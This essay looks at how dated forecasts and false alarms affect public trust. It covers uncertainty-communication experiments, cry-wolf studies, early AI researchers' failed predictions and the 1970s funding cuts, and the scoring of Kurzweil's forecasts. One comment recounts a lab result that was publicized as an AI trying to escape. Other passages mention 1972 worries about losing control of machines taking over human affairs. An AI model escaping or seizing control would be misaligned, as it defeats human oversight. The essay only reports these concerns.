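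These experiments all concerned present facts, which someone could in principle check. In *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023) surveyed 10,519 people in 12 countries during the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic about the share of infected people in their seventies who needed hospital care. Giving a range again lowered trust in the number a little and had no significant effect on trust in its source. Saying that the number was uncertain without saying by how much lowered trust in both.

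Another study, of 2,309 people in the UK, compared an estimate of the past week's daily deaths with a forecast for the coming week. Participants who saw only a single figure, or a figure with a range, considered the forecast less certain than the estimate but trusted it no less, and adding the range made no significant difference. The forecast covered only a week, whereas warnings about AI or the climate typically cover decades. But Kerr and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which people who saw a range for future COVID-19 deaths expressed less trust in scientists generally.

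*Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?* (Gaertig and Simmons, 2018) reports 11 studies in which 4,806 participants forecast uncertain events after receiving advice. Participants rated confident advisors above those who said they were "not sure", but they didn't rate advisors lower for giving a range or a probability, or for saying that one outcome was more likely than another. When they had to choose between two advisors, they more often picked the one whose advice was uncertain. Chicago Booth's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence* notes one exception, that people disliked it when a confident-seeming advisor added "probably".

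In follow-up work, Gaertig and Simmons (2023) added confidence intervals (ranges likely to contain the true value) to an advisor's forecasts. In all but one study, participants chose the advisor's forecast over their own more often when it came with an interval, though the difference wasn't always statistically significant.

So a forecaster who replaces "2031" with "probably between 2029 and 2040" probably loses little trust, and one who says only "it's very uncertain" may lose more. It is less clear whether this counts against people who refuse to give a date. Yudkowsky and Soares express great confidence about what superintelligence would do and none about when it will arrive, and none of these experiments presented that combination. The experiments also measured how people respond to advice they already have, not how widely it spreads. Unqualified climate forecasts, for example, have spread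 further than hedged ones.

### False alarms

The cry-wolf effect is a drop in people's response to warnings after earlier ones proved false. The name comes from Aesop's fable, in which a shepherd boy raises so many false alarms that nobody comes when a real wolf arrives.

The best controlled test of how a wrong forecast affects trust is a game about icy roads. *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015) reports the experiment, and LeClerc's doctoral dissertation, *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty* (2014), gives more detail. Students played the manager of a road maintenance company for 60 winter nights. Salting the roads cost $1,000, and leaving them unsalted on a night that froze cost $5,000. Each night the students saw a temperature forecast and, except in a control group, advice from a computerised aid on whether to salt.

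The experimenters varied how readily the aid advised salting. They also showed some students the probability of freezing, to test whether this would help. The analysis covered 354 students, and the table averages those who saw the probability with those who didn't. A compliance score of 1.00 means that the choices of students with the advice matched it no more closely than the control group's did.

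| Aid advised salt when the chance of freezing reached | Nights with advice to salt | False alarms | Freezing nights missed, out of 18 | Trust (1 to 6) | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 56 | 38 (68%) | 0 | 2.33 | 1.05 |
| 20% | 45 | 29 (64%) | 2 | 2.63 | 1.16 |
| 30% | 30 | 18 (60%) | 6 | 2.74 | 1.17 |
| 40% | 15 | 8 (53%) | 11 | 2.76 | 1.00 |

Trust rose as false alarms became rarer (the cry-wolf effect), but by less than half a point on a six-point scale. Compliance also rose at first, then fell sharply at the 40% threshold, perhaps because the aid was missing most freezing nights by then. Giving fewer warnings to protect an aid's reputation can lead people to ignore it.

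Showing the probability of freezing helped more than reducing false alarms. Among students with the 20% aid, those who also saw this probability made better decisions and complied more (1.20 against 1.11). Their trust was also higher, but the difference was only marginally significant. Raising the aid's threshold from 20% to 30% without showing the probability made no significant difference to decisions, trust or compliance.

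The game also shows that advice can be good even when most of its warnings are false. Salting cost a fifth as much as an untreated freeze, so it was worth salting whenever the chance of freezing was at least 20%. The aid that used this threshold gave the best advice available, yet nearly two thirds of its warnings were false. The right-mistake defence depends on the same arithmetic, in which a larger potential loss justifies more false alarms. If an untreated freeze had cost $100,000, salting would have been worthwhile at a 1% chance, and warnings issued at exactly that chance would be false 99 times in 100.

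In an earlier version of the game, about 60% of the aid's warnings were false, and students followed its advice for an average of three nights before abandoning it. LeClerc also varied the quality of the forecasts in that version. Students who saw the less accurate forecasts first didn't regain their trust when the forecasts improved, though seeing probabilities kept trust higher overall. A forecaster whose early dated predictions fail may therefore have trouble regaining trust even if later ones are accurate.

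Students who risk only a few dollars of prize money in an experiment might be more careful when their lives are in danger. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) compares casualties from tornadoes between 1986 and 2004 in parts of the United States where different shares of tornado warnings were false, holding other factors constant. Where the share of false warnings was one standard deviation higher, expected deaths were 12% to 29% higher and expected injuries 14% to 32% higher. Simmons and Sutter estimated that the national decline in false warnings over the period had cut deaths by 4% to 11%.

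A later survey of residents of the southeastern United States gave much less reason to worry, because a county's actual rate of false tornado alarms did not predict whether people there took protective action. Respondents thought warnings were more accurate than they were, and their beliefs about false alarms were unrelated to the actual rate. Deaths are more reliable evidence than people's accounts of their own behaviour, so the casualty study probably deserves more weight. But it can't show who heard a warning and ignored it, and places with many false alarms may differ in ways the study couldn't measure.

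Recent work hasn't settled how a wrong forecast affects trust. Earlier driving-simulator studies disagreed about whether more false alarms make drivers less responsive. In *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* (2026), participants watching road scenes ignored warning sounds whether these were fairly reliable or not. *Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts* (2026) argues that compliance erodes most when people treat each alert as a yes-or-no prediction, and recommends presenting alerts as signs of raised risk, as fire-danger ratings do. A 2025 review of disease warnings, *Challenges and Strategies for the Development and Implementation of Climate‐Informed Early Warning*, says that when prevention works and no outbreak appears, people may doubt that the warning was valid. The year-2000 repairs ran into the same problem.

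### The charge against people who warn about AI

At the *New York Times* DealBook Summit in December 2024, the columnist Kevin Roose said that AI safety advocates had a "crying wolf problem". He said people were starting to discount the advocates' predictions because AI systems "keep being released and keep not ending the world". On the same panel, the venture capitalist Sarah Guo said more broadly that everything from trains to electricity was once "considered the end of the world".

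A contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site where many members worry about AI, checked both claims. To check Guo's, the contributor searched for past fears that a technology would end the world.

- Victorian doctors did speculate that the motion of trains caused madness, and railway by-laws gave "insane persons" a separate carriage. Nobody seems to have proposed a way for trains to end the world.
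- New Yorkers feared overhead electric wires after a series of fatal accidents, including the death of a telegraph lineman in full public view. Thomas Edison spread alarm about his rival's alternating current. These fears also concerned local deaths.
- The Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, did prompt an apocalyptic fear. In 2008 a man in Hawaii sued to stop it, saying it could create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. Physicists overwhelmingly disagreed with him.

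The writer found no earlier case in which many leading experts on a civilian technology thought it might kill everyone, as some leading AI researchers do. (This excludes nuclear weapons, which the writer thinks people are right to fear.) The search was informal and the writer sympathises with the people under attack, but Guo offered no example. Even a long list of mistaken panics would only show how often people exaggerate new dangers, not what is wrong with the present argument.

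Roose's charge is more serious because it concerns the record of the people now giving the warnings. The writer asked on Twitter for specific predictions of AI catastrophe whose dates had passed, and nobody produced one that qualified. Fewer than 10,000 people saw the request, and many of them already agreed with the writer, but anyone who wanted to embarrass AI safety advocates had good reason to reply. The best-known public statements of 2023, including the open letter asking for a pause, contained no dates for a catastrophe. Hinton said that year that AI smarter than people might arrive in 5 to 20 years, a range that ends in 2043.

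The replies did include proposals for regulation that now look excessive. In a 2023 report, The Future Society, a non-profit organisation, recommended strict controls on AI models trained with 10²³ or more computing operations, including pausing development of any that couldn't be shown to be trustworthy. Meta had already released a model above that size, and it caused no disaster. The writer insists that proposing a rule isn't the same as predicting what will happen without it. That is logically correct, since a cautious rule can be sensible at a 1% risk. But in the share-price experiments, people judged the advisor by the recommendation they thought they had heard, so an audience may well count an unnecessary rule as a false alarm.

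Exaggeration by allies can do similar damage. In the comments below the post, a researcher complained that a popular social media account had presented one of his lab results as if an AI had tried to escape in the real world. Another commenter thought the account's summary was fair. People who can't tell such accounts from the researchers will probably trust both less.

However, Roose's reasoning is flawed because most of the people he had in mind fear future systems much more capable than the ones companies had released, so a harmless chatbot is weak evidence against their warnings. He also gave no evidence that people were discounting the warnings, and the forum writer, who doubted that they were, had no survey to show otherwise. The writer did accept that if AI able to disempower humanity hasn't appeared within ten years, by about 2035, it will be fair to say that the movement cried wolf.

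The experiments on false alarms can't predict how an audience would react in 2035. The students in the road game saw 18 freezing nights out of 60 in one sitting, so they could learn how reliable the aid's advice was. People who live with tornadoes also get new evidence every year. No AI has caused a global catastrophe, so nobody can calculate what share of such warnings come true, and a year without one looks much the same whether the danger is some way off or doesn't exist.

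Hurricane evacuations are a somewhat closer comparison, since they are costly and years can pass between them. LeClerc cites field research suggesting that most people who evacuate unnecessarily will evacuate again in a later emergency. But those people know what hurricanes have done to other towns, while people warned about superintelligence have no such example.

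## Early AI research: ten-year predictions and the funding cuts of the 1970s

The founders of AI research made dated forecasts in the 1950s and 1960s, and nearly all of those dates have passed. One of the most famous of these predictions is probably fake. Many histories say the field lost its funding in the 1970s because the forecasts were wrong, though historians disagree about whether this slump, later named the first "AI winter", happened at all. If those histories are right, it is probably the best-known case of an audience punishing people for wrong dates.

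### Four predictions for 1967

In 1957 Herbert Simon, who later won the Nobel prize in economics, gave a talk to the Operations Research Society of America that he had written with Allen Newell. The two had helped build a program that proved mathematical theorems. Simon said that machines now existed "that think, that learn, and that create", and made four predictions for the next ten years. A journal printed the talk in 1958, and the blog Conversable Economist reproduces the predictions.

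The table below compares the predictions with what followed. Much of its middle column comes from the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, 1973), a survey of AI. The mathematician James Lighthill finished it in 1972 for Britain's Science Research Council, which funded most university science.

| Prediction for 1967 | Around 1972 | Later |
|---|---|---|
| A computer will be world chess champion, unless the rules bar it | The best programs played like English county club players | IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 |
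| A computer will discover and prove an important new theorem | Early hopes for automatic theorem proving had faded | A program settled the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem from the 1930s, in 1996, and AI has proved more famous results since |
| A computer will write music that critics accept as having considerable aesthetic value | Hard to score, because Simon didn't say which critics | Still partly a matter of taste |
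| Most theories in psychology will take the form of computer programs, or of statements about them | Computer models had influenced psychology without taking it over | Hasn't happened |

The music prediction was the safest, because a computer at the University of Illinois was already composing in the style of Palestrina, and Simon said a competent judge had found the results interesting. The chess prediction took forty years to come true instead of ten.

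Simon's confidence was less foolish than it now looks. *AI prediction case study 1* points out that computers in the 1950s were already doing mathematics that only highly skilled people could do, and that nobody had reason to think parsing an English sentence would be much harder. *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?* (Muehlhauser, 2016), a study for a charitable funder, quotes a history according to which early researchers believed that a program that could play great chess would have reached the core of human intelligence. Deep Blue showed that they were wrong, since it could play chess and do almost nothing else. A computer chess champion in 1967 would therefore have proved less about AI than Simon's listeners would have assumed.

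The mathematician Richard Bellman called Simon and Newell's claims "magnificent" but "not scientific writing" (Garvey 2018, *Broken Promises & Empty Threats*). Simon and Newell replied that they had a duty to speak. They wanted to "induce some intellectual leaders in our society to concern themselves" with developments they thought were only a decade away. They defended their promises much as people who warn of risk defend a date, as a way to make others prepare in time.

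In 1998 the computer scientist William Rapaport wrote to ask Simon where he had published the chess prediction. In his reply, published in *citation needed for your prediction about chess* (Rapaport and Simon, 1998), Simon called the four predictions "a highly successful exercise in futurology". He said he would make them again in the same position, for the same reasons, and added, "Some people never seem to learn." He didn't explain what made them successful, and referred Rapaport to the original article for his reasons for making them. They did badly as forecasts of what would happen by 1967 but much better at getting attention, which he and Newell had told Bellman they wanted. Simon didn't say in the letter that he was judging them that way.

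### Twenty years, a generation, and 1978

Simon also predicted in 1960 that machines would be able to do all human work "within twenty years". Muehlhauser doubts Simon meant human-level AI, because in the same passage he says people would keep a comparative advantage in some jobs, such as operating earth-moving equipment and serving customers face to face.

That defence doesn't quite work. Comparative advantage is the economic principle that people should do the work they are least bad at, relative to others. A lawyer who types faster than her secretary still gains by leaving the typing to him. Simon could therefore believe that machines would be able to do every job while people still held some of them, and his sentence describes what machines would be capable of "technologically". In another passage from 1960, which the historian Thomas Haigh quotes in *There Was No 'First AI Winter'* in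 Communications of the ACM, Simon expected machines able to replace "any and all human functions in organizations" in much less than 25 years. The context does show that he wasn't forecasting mass unemployment by 1980, but he was still badly wrong about what machines would be able to do.

Marvin Minsky, who co-founded the AI laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), was sometimes more careful. In 1961 he said that machines "may surpass us in general intelligence" within "our lifetime". He was 33 and lived until 2016, but because he said "may", the statement can't be judged right or wrong. In 1967 he dropped the hedge and wrote that he was "convinced" that "within a generation" few parts of the intellect would remain out of machines' reach and the problem of creating AI would be "substantially solved". Even if a generation is taken as a generous thirty years, the deadline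 was 1997.

I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had worked as a codebreaker in the Second World War, quantified the uncertainty in his predictions. In 1959 he thought people would probably build "a really useful artificial brain" within a hundred years. If they did, he guessed it would take 20 years, "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", or until some time between 1972 and 1989. He expected the machine to then design better machines, and people to no longer need to work. In *The Scientist Speculates* (Good, 1962) he guessed that this explosive growth of science would come in 1978 and cost between about $50 million and $5 billion. In 1965 he wrote that an "ultraintelligent machine", far better than any person at every intellectual activity, would more likely than not exist before 2000. By 1970 his date was "c. 1994 ± 10".

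In the eight years from 1962 to 1970, Good moved his central date back 16 years, from 1978 to 1994. This need not have been evasion, though it looks like it, because years of little progress can honestly move a forecaster's date back by more than a year each. Good also changed his date well before 1978, so he wasn't explaining away a missed prediction. His new range ended in 2004, and when that year passed without an ultraintelligent machine, anyone could see that he had been wrong.

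### The prediction Minsky denied

In November 1970 *Life* magazine published an article by Brad Darrach about Shakey, a wheeled robot at the Stanford Research Institute. Darrach quoted Minsky as saying that "in from three to eight years" there would be a machine with the general intelligence of an average person. The machine would be able to read Shakespeare and grease a car, and it would reach genius level within months of starting to educate itself. Writers still cite the prediction as a prime example of AI hype.

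Muehlhauser collected the evidence against the quotation. Minsky denied it as soon as he saw it in print and wrote a long rebuttal, and in an interview published in 1997 he said that Darrach had made it up. Bert Raphael, a researcher who had spent a lot of time with Darrach, said the article contained many imaginary quotations and others taken completely out of context. Darrach described the robot hurrying from office to office, but Raphael said nobody had demonstrated anything to Darrach because the team was changing computers at the time. The article also misspells Shakey's name, calls Alan Turing "Ronald", and describes the robot as able to explore the Moon for months without instructions from Earth, when it could barely manage a straight corridor.

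It's less certain what Minsky did believe in 1970. He later said he had shared John McCarthy's view that an intelligent machine might take anywhere from four to four hundred years. The earliest record Muehlhauser found of Minsky saying this dates from 1981, and what he published in 1967 was much more optimistic. Even so, "three to eight years" doesn't belong in a count of failed forecasts. A false quotation can damage trust in a speaker as much as a real one if readers never hear the denial.

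### What the other researchers thought

The famous predictions came from a few unusually optimistic people, and most early publications on AI gave no timetable. Claude Shannon, another of the field's founders, wrote in 1963 that machines smarter than people were "a long way in the future", if they ever came.

Some listeners were openly unconvinced. At a panel discussion in 1961, McCarthy told John Pierce, who ran research at Bell Labs, that Pierce's general picture of computing was "almost completely false" because it ignored how quickly the field was changing. Minsky then offered several bets on what existing computers could do if properly programmed. "These are nice bets, but how long do we have to wait?" Pierce replied. "Will I live so long?" After reading such exchanges, Muehlhauser guesses that a few hours' reading could have swept him up in the optimism, but thinks 40 hours of research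 would probably have brought him closer to Shannon and Pierce.

The best evidence of ordinary opinion is a survey that asked 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near the field when computers would show intelligence at the level of an adult human. Donald Michie, who headed Edinburgh University's AI department and had worked with Good as a wartime codebreaker, published the results in *Nature* in "Machines and the Theory of Intelligence" (1973).

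| Answer in 1972 | Share | Latest date implied |
|---|---|---|
| Within 20 years | 27% | 1992 |
| In 20 to 50 years | 32% | 2022 |
| In more than 50 years | 42% | None |

The shares add up to 101% because of rounding. The largest group has turned out to be right by most definitions of human-level intelligence, and the first group was clearly wrong. AI Impacts' *Michie and overoptimism* notes that the median respondent chose the 50-year option and so was no more hopeful than many later experts. It also notes that the survey had 63 respondents, while the dataset that Armstrong and Sotala used has only 11 other pre-1980 predictions. A critic who relies on the famous quotations judges the field by its boldest members. Still, about a quarter of the respondents expected human-level machines by 1992, so Simon and Minsky weren't alone.

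### The case that missed dates cost the field its money

*A brief history of AI* (2021) gives the standard account, in which exaggerated expert predictions and public hype led governments to cut AI research. The account centers on two official reports, one on machine translation in 1966 and Lighthill's in 1973. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021) adds a US Defense Department study, also from 1973, that was extremely negative about AI's prospects.

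The machine translation report came from a committee sponsored by the Defense Department, the National Science Foundation and the Central Intelligence Agency. The committee found that there had been no machine translation of general scientific text and that "none is in immediate prospect". American funding for the work then largely stopped. This is the clearest of the cuts, but the committee's complaint was that the government had paid for translations and had nothing usable to show for its money. That complaint would have been just as damaging if nobody had ever predicted a date.

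In the United States, most AI money came from the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, later DARPA), part of the Defense Department. Garvey argues that researchers won this money by making promises and later lost it because of them. He cites the roboticist Hans Moravec, who recalled that researchers had promised ARPA too much, fallen well short, and felt unable to promise less in their next proposal, "so they promised more". Moravec said ARPA cut contracts worth two million dollars a year to almost nothing to teach some of them a lesson.

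Moravec knew the people involved, but he was recalling events from years before. He was also describing promises in funding proposals, and a funder can hold researchers to those regardless of what Simon told a conference in 1957. Garvey's claim that Simon and Newell's public predictions brought in the money is even weaker. By Haigh's account, ARPA gave its early AI grants mostly to MIT and Stanford, through personal connections and without formal competition. Simon and Newell's own university, now Carnegie Mellon, did not at first receive comparable funding.

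Lighthill's report is the best evidence that dated forecasts did harm, because he discusses them. He sorted AI research into practical automation, computer studies of the brain, and a "bridge" between them that he called building robots. He approved of automation and brain studies, with reservations. He thought the bridge, which included most work on general intelligence, was failing, and he doubted whether AI was a single field without it. The main technical reason he gave for the failure was the combinatorial explosion. As a program has more facts, the number of ways to combine them grows so fast that no computer can search them all.

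He then asked whether it was fair to judge robot builders by their early hopes, since some of them now admitted they had been naive. He decided some comparison of past hopes with results was justified because people were still making "wild predictions". Scientists he respected had told him in letters that an all-purpose intelligence was possible in the 1980s and that machines might exceed human intelligence by 2000. He wrote that anyone hearing such predictions in 1972 would be wise to check how earlier ones had turned out.

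The forecasts led Lighthill to apply a harsher standard, but they probably didn't decide his verdict, since he would have cited the combinatorial explosion and the weak chess programs anyway. The researchers who wrote to him also seem to have made bolder forecasts than most. Michie published the survey, which gave much longer timetables, about seven months after Lighthill finished writing.

The report hurt AI research in Britain. Bushell (2025) writes in *Brain boxes* that money for basic AI research there dried up quickly. An introduction to an online edition of the report describes a "massive loss of confidence" among British academics and funders that lasted almost a decade.

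### Other reasons to cut

The Science Research Council had its own reasons to want a critical report. Michie's department was asking for an expensive American computer, and the department's leaders had been quarrelling over administration and access to equipment. The council had already begun to worry that British AI wasn't producing results. *What is science for?* (Agar, 2020) shows from Lighthill's papers that the council steered the supposedly independent report in advance. Haigh goes further and says the council commissioned the report specifically to justify withdrawing money from Michie's laboratory.

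Agar also finds a motive in Lighthill's career. Lighthill had always believed that the best research stays close to practical problems. Research on general intelligence had no customer, so it conflicted with that principle whether or not researchers had met their predicted dates. Some of the harshest testimony came from within the field. Christopher Longuet-Higgins, who had moved to Edinburgh to work with Michie, sided with Lighthill because he thought AI's value lay in explaining the human mind. The psychologist Stuart Sutherland disagreed, replying that research on general intelligence had clear scientific aims of its own.

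Lighthill made a forecast too, that the bridge work would lose prestige over the next 25 years and then lose funding. He was advising the body that decided the funding, so his forecast could help cause the cuts.

A rival explanation for the American cuts is political. During the Vietnam War, Congress worried about military influence over universities. *Man and Machine* (2013) describes how the Mansfield Amendment of 1969 pressed ARPA to fund research with a direct military mission rather than open-ended work. Haigh writes that ARPA was explicitly barred in 1973 from funding work without a direct military purpose. These rules applied to every field ARPA funded, so AI laboratories would have faced harder questions even if all their predictions had come true. Meeting those predictions would have helped them answer, though, because a working translator or speech recogniser would have had obvious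 military uses.

It is also hard to tell from the record how much the failed predictions and the failed research each mattered to funders, who saw both. The predictions and the research failed for the same reason, which was that the problems were much harder than anyone had thought. In the 1970s, mathematicians began to show that many of the tasks AI researchers had chosen were fundamentally hard. *The Mathematics of AI Winters* (2026) argues that such limits made the field vulnerable, but doesn't claim that they were the only cause of the slumps.

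### Was there a winter at all?

Haigh argues that there was no general AI winter in the 1970s. He points to the membership of SIGART, the AI interest group of the main American society for computer scientists. SIGART had 1,241 members in 1973, about twice as many as in 1969, and 3,500 by mid-1978, in the middle of the supposed winter. The society as a whole grew by less than 50% between 1969 and 1978. Printed uses of the term "artificial intelligence" also rose steadily through the decade.

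The AI researcher Nils Nilsson, whose history Muehlhauser quotes, calls the years from about 1975 to 1985 "boomtimes". He accepts that the Mansfield Amendment and the Lighthill report caused trouble for basic research, but says the promise of useful applications kept overall funding up.

SIGART membership doesn't measure funding, since people could join for a small fee without ever receiving a grant. Haigh accepts that ARPA's favoured laboratories may well have suffered, and suggests that the story of a collapse spread because people from those laboratories gave the speeches and wrote the memoirs. The evidence supports a much smaller penalty than the standard account describes, with a real cut in Britain that lasted until the early 1980s, a loss of easily obtained funding at a few American laboratories, and growth nearly everywhere else.

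During the next boom, in the early 1980s, companies and governments invested heavily in expert systems, which are programs that apply rules gathered from specialists to a single narrow job. Muehlhauser found little sign that the excitement was about human-level AI. The money still disappeared, and *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, in Communications of the ACM, calls the slump of the late 1980s the real AI winter. Overselling products is evidently enough to cause a funding crash, even without a missed date for human-level AI.

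The people who made the predictions also don't seem to have suffered much. Simon and Newell shared the Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, in 1975, eight years after their deadline, and Simon won his Nobel prize in 1978. Such awards recognise older work, so they show only that the failed forecasts didn't stop that work from being honoured. Some colleagues did resent the predictions. In *Review of “Artificial Intelligence”*, his 1974 reply to Lighthill, McCarthy rejected most of the criticism but complained about researchers who invented a general scheme for intelligence and then published predictions of what computers would achieve by when. One of his examples was Simon and Newell's program, the General Problem Solver. He wrote that other AI researchers would find it "a great relief" if such people expressed their hopes more cautiously.

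### "Five to 500 years"

McCarthy had made a dated forecast himself, betting £250 that a computer would play much better chess by 1978, and he lost. In the review he wrote that he didn't see how to set a date by which master-level chess must be solved. A reporter quoted him in 1977 as saying that human-level AI needed conceptual breakthroughs, or "1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project", with the Einsteins first. He added, "I believe it'll take five to 500 years."

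This is technically a forecast. It would have failed if AI had arrived before 1982, and will fail if AI hasn't arrived by 2477. But it gives little information about the years between, because McCarthy didn't say how likely he thought each part of that range was. If he thought AI was as likely to take 5 to 10 years as 10 to 20, and so on for each doubling, his median was 50 years, or 2027. If he thought every year equally likely, his median was 2229. A government would plan very differently for those two dates.

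According to Muehlhauser, most AI researchers had realised by the mid-1970s how hard AI was and had become wary of optimistic predictions. The collection of forecasts he studied contains only three individual predictions of human-level AI published between 1971 and 1992, two of them by Moravec. He knew of no expert survey on the question between 1972 and 2005.

One benefit of this caution was that older researchers warned younger ones against overclaiming when funding returned in the 1980s. The term "AI winter" first appeared at a panel of senior researchers in 1984, as something to avoid. But not giving dates also made it easier to put off thinking about the dangers.

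*The 'artificial intelligentsia' and its discontents* (Powell, 2023) describes a June 1972 meeting at Villa Serbelloni on Lake Como, where Michie had gathered ten men, most of them AI researchers, to discuss the social effects of machine intelligence. They listed risks that still sound current, including "loss of control through inability to understand complex systems", tools for political megalomaniacs, and cut-throat international competition. McCarthy said it was "too early to speculate". The group's closing statement committed nobody to further work.

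Powell thinks "too early" was disingenuous. The participants had speculated freely for days, and on both the first and last days Michie had given them the same questionnaire asking when human-level machines would arrive. She attributes the delay partly to worries about funding, which were reasonable because Lighthill had written to Michie about his inquiry that February.

"Too early" is a claim about timing. If human-level machines were fifty years away and learning to control them would take ten, the group could safely wait until about 2012. Without an estimate of either number, nobody could say when to stop waiting. Good did give readers a date to prepare for, though it was wrong.

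The delay may have done little harm in the 1970s, when a robot struggled with corridors and there was little to experiment on, but the loss of information is easier to see. The 1972 survey also asked about the risk that intelligent machines would eventually take over human affairs. According to AI Impacts' *Michie Survey*, about half of respondents called it negligible, and most of the rest called it substantial. If someone had repeated the survey every few years, later researchers would have known whether their predecessors grew more worried as the machines improved, and would have had thirty years of dated forecasts to score.

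## Transhumanists: decades of dated predictions

AI researchers had mostly stopped naming dates for human-level AI by the 1980s, but others continued. Muehlhauser found that three groups made about 70% of the individual AI forecasts he studied. One was a tight-knit set of futurists who emerged in the 1990s, several of them transhumanists. They had reason to be careful, because members of the Extropians mailing list, where many transhumanists met, knew how Simon and Newell's forecasts for 1967 had turned out. Sullivan (1997), in *Simon and Newell's classic AI predictions*, reposted those forecasts there because the list was producing so many new ones.

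Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, gave one of the most influential dates in his 1993 essay *The Coming Technological Singularity*. By "singularity" he meant the point at which people create an intelligence greater than their own, after which he thought nobody could foresee events. The essay was also a warning, and it listed human extinction among the possible results. Vinge wrote that the means to create such an intelligence would exist within thirty years. He acknowledged that AI enthusiasts had already been making such claims for thirty years, and he committed himself to specific dates, writing that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030.

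Vinge's forecast is better than most from the period because it gives both an earliest and a latest date, so the singularity could have come too early or too late for it. Its weakness is that "surprised", like "could", doesn't specify a probability. Vinge died in 2024, before the latest date had passed.

### Scoring the year 2009

Ray Kurzweil made far more dated predictions that can be scored. He is an inventor whose machines include one that reads printed text aloud to blind people, and he says he began studying trends because most inventions fail through bad timing. His central idea is a "law of accelerating returns", by which information technology becomes exponentially more powerful and cheaper regardless of what happens to the economy or to any one type of machine. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) he used it to predict life in 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099.

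Early in 2010 the blogger Michael Anissimov, who seems to have admired Kurzweil, listed seven of Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 that looked wrong. Kurzweil answered that he had made 108 and that 102 were entirely or "essentially" correct. That October he published a longer review, *How My Predictions Are Faring* (Kurzweil, 2010), in which he counted 147 predictions for 2009 in the same book and judged 115 entirely correct, 12 essentially correct, 17 partially correct and 3 wrong. "Essentially correct" meant that he expected the prediction to come true within a year or two.

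He complained, reasonably, that critics picked out his few mistakes and ignored the rest. Stuart Armstrong, who also worked on the studies of AI predictions described earlier, avoided this problem by sampling at random. He counted 63 paragraphs of predictions in the chapter on 2009, drew ten, and judged five more or less true, four more or less false and one impossible to classify. If 86% of the paragraphs had been right, a random ten would have contained six or fewer right ones only about 4% of the time.

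Armstrong then had other people do the scoring and published the results as *Assessing Kurzweil* (Armstrong, 2013). He split the chapter into 172 statements and gave them in random order to nine volunteers, who marked each one they reached as true, weakly true, undecidable, weakly false or false. People on Youtopia, a site where volunteers earned points for good deeds, scored the statements separately.

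Dan Luu, a software engineer, later scored a different list of Kurzweil's predictions, the one on Wikipedia. He chose it because the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis had linked to it in an article repeating the 86% figure, and he used the version from when the article came out.

| Who scored | What they scored | Right or mostly right |
|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, early 2010 | 108 predictions for 2009 | 94% |
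| Kurzweil, October 2010 | 147 predictions for 2009 | 86% |
| Armstrong's nine volunteers | 172 statements for 2009 | 42% |
| Youtopia volunteers | The same statements | 30% |
| Luu | Wikipedia's list, covering several years | 7% |

The nine volunteers called 46% of the statements false or weakly false, and the Youtopia group 57%. Luu's figure isn't strictly comparable with the others because the list was different.

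### Are cables disappearing?

One prediction shows where the gap comes from. Kurzweil wrote of 2009, "Cables are disappearing," and said that pointing devices, microphones, displays, printers and "the occasional keyboard" would communicate by short-distance wireless.

Kurzweil marked this correct. He pointed to the growing use of Bluetooth and Wi-Fi, and noted that he hadn't said the cables would be gone by then.

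Armstrong rated Kurzweil's prediction weakly true because wireless parts had become more common, although he still saw plenty of cables in his office. A reader who checked the five named devices thought Kurzweil was right about microphones, wrong about displays and mostly wrong about the other three. Another reader rated the prediction false because wired mice, displays and printers were still more common than wireless ones.

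The disagreement was mostly about how to read the prediction, not about the state of office equipment in 2009. "Are disappearing" can describe a trend that has barely started or one that is nearly over, and Kurzweil chose the reading that suited him. The second sentence is easier to test, but a judge still has to decide whether one device out of five earns any credit. Depending on these judgments, the same prediction can count as correct in Kurzweil's total, as "weakly true" in the volunteers' total, or not at all.

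Armstrong told volunteers to allow anything that had happened by the end of 2011, and not to mark a prediction down for being obvious. But they had to ask whether somebody in 1999 could have profited from believing it, and to give ambiguous sentences no benefit of the doubt. Kurzweil was lenient about both timing and wording when he scored his own predictions. He had predicted that people would typically have at least a dozen networked computers on and around their bodies, and scored this "essentially correct" by counting the printer on the desk. He added that chips with several processing cores would soon push the number past twelve. He called three-dimensional chips "commonly used" while citing a forecast that they would make up 6% of the semiconductor market by 2015.

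Kurzweil did not count the predictions he graded "partially correct" toward his 86%. He gave that grade to his prediction that people would create most text by dictation, although he accepted that they didn't. Armstrong marked it false.

Some of the difference may come from the volunteers' assessment. Commenters on Armstrong's results pointed out that ordinary readers may not know how far a new technology has spread, and that when one prediction fails, others that depend on it fail too, so splitting the chapter more finely counts a single mistake several times. The errors on Kurzweil's side are easier to see, though, and nearly all of them favour him. In IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism*, the former *Scientific American* editor John Rennie makes the harsher charge that Kurzweil's predictions have so many loopholes that they "border on the unfalsifiable". Rennie also thought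 the clearest successes weren't very original. Kurzweil's admirers credit him with foreseeing the public internet in 1990, but by then the French had been using state-issued terminals for years to look up phone numbers and book trains.

A score of 30% or 42% is still respectable, because there are many more ways for a specific statement about 2009 to be false than true. Armstrong called Kurzweil an acceptable forecaster with very poor self-assessment. For a rough comparison, Holden Karnofsky's blog Cold Takes covers the long-range predictions of three science-fiction writers. Isaac Asimov and Arthur C. Clarke each got about half right, and Robert Heinlein closer to 35%. They were looking 30 to 50 years ahead or more, and different people judged their predictions, so the comparison doesn't settle who was better.

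Kurzweil's predictions for 2019, from the same book, did worse. In 2020 Armstrong recruited 34 assessors, including Kokotajlo, and they made 3,078 judgements on 105 statements. About 24% of the judgements were "true" or "weakly true" and about 65% were "false" or "weakly false", including the half of all judgements that were simply "false". Five statements, all about convincing virtual reality or remote touch, were rated false by every assessor who judged them.

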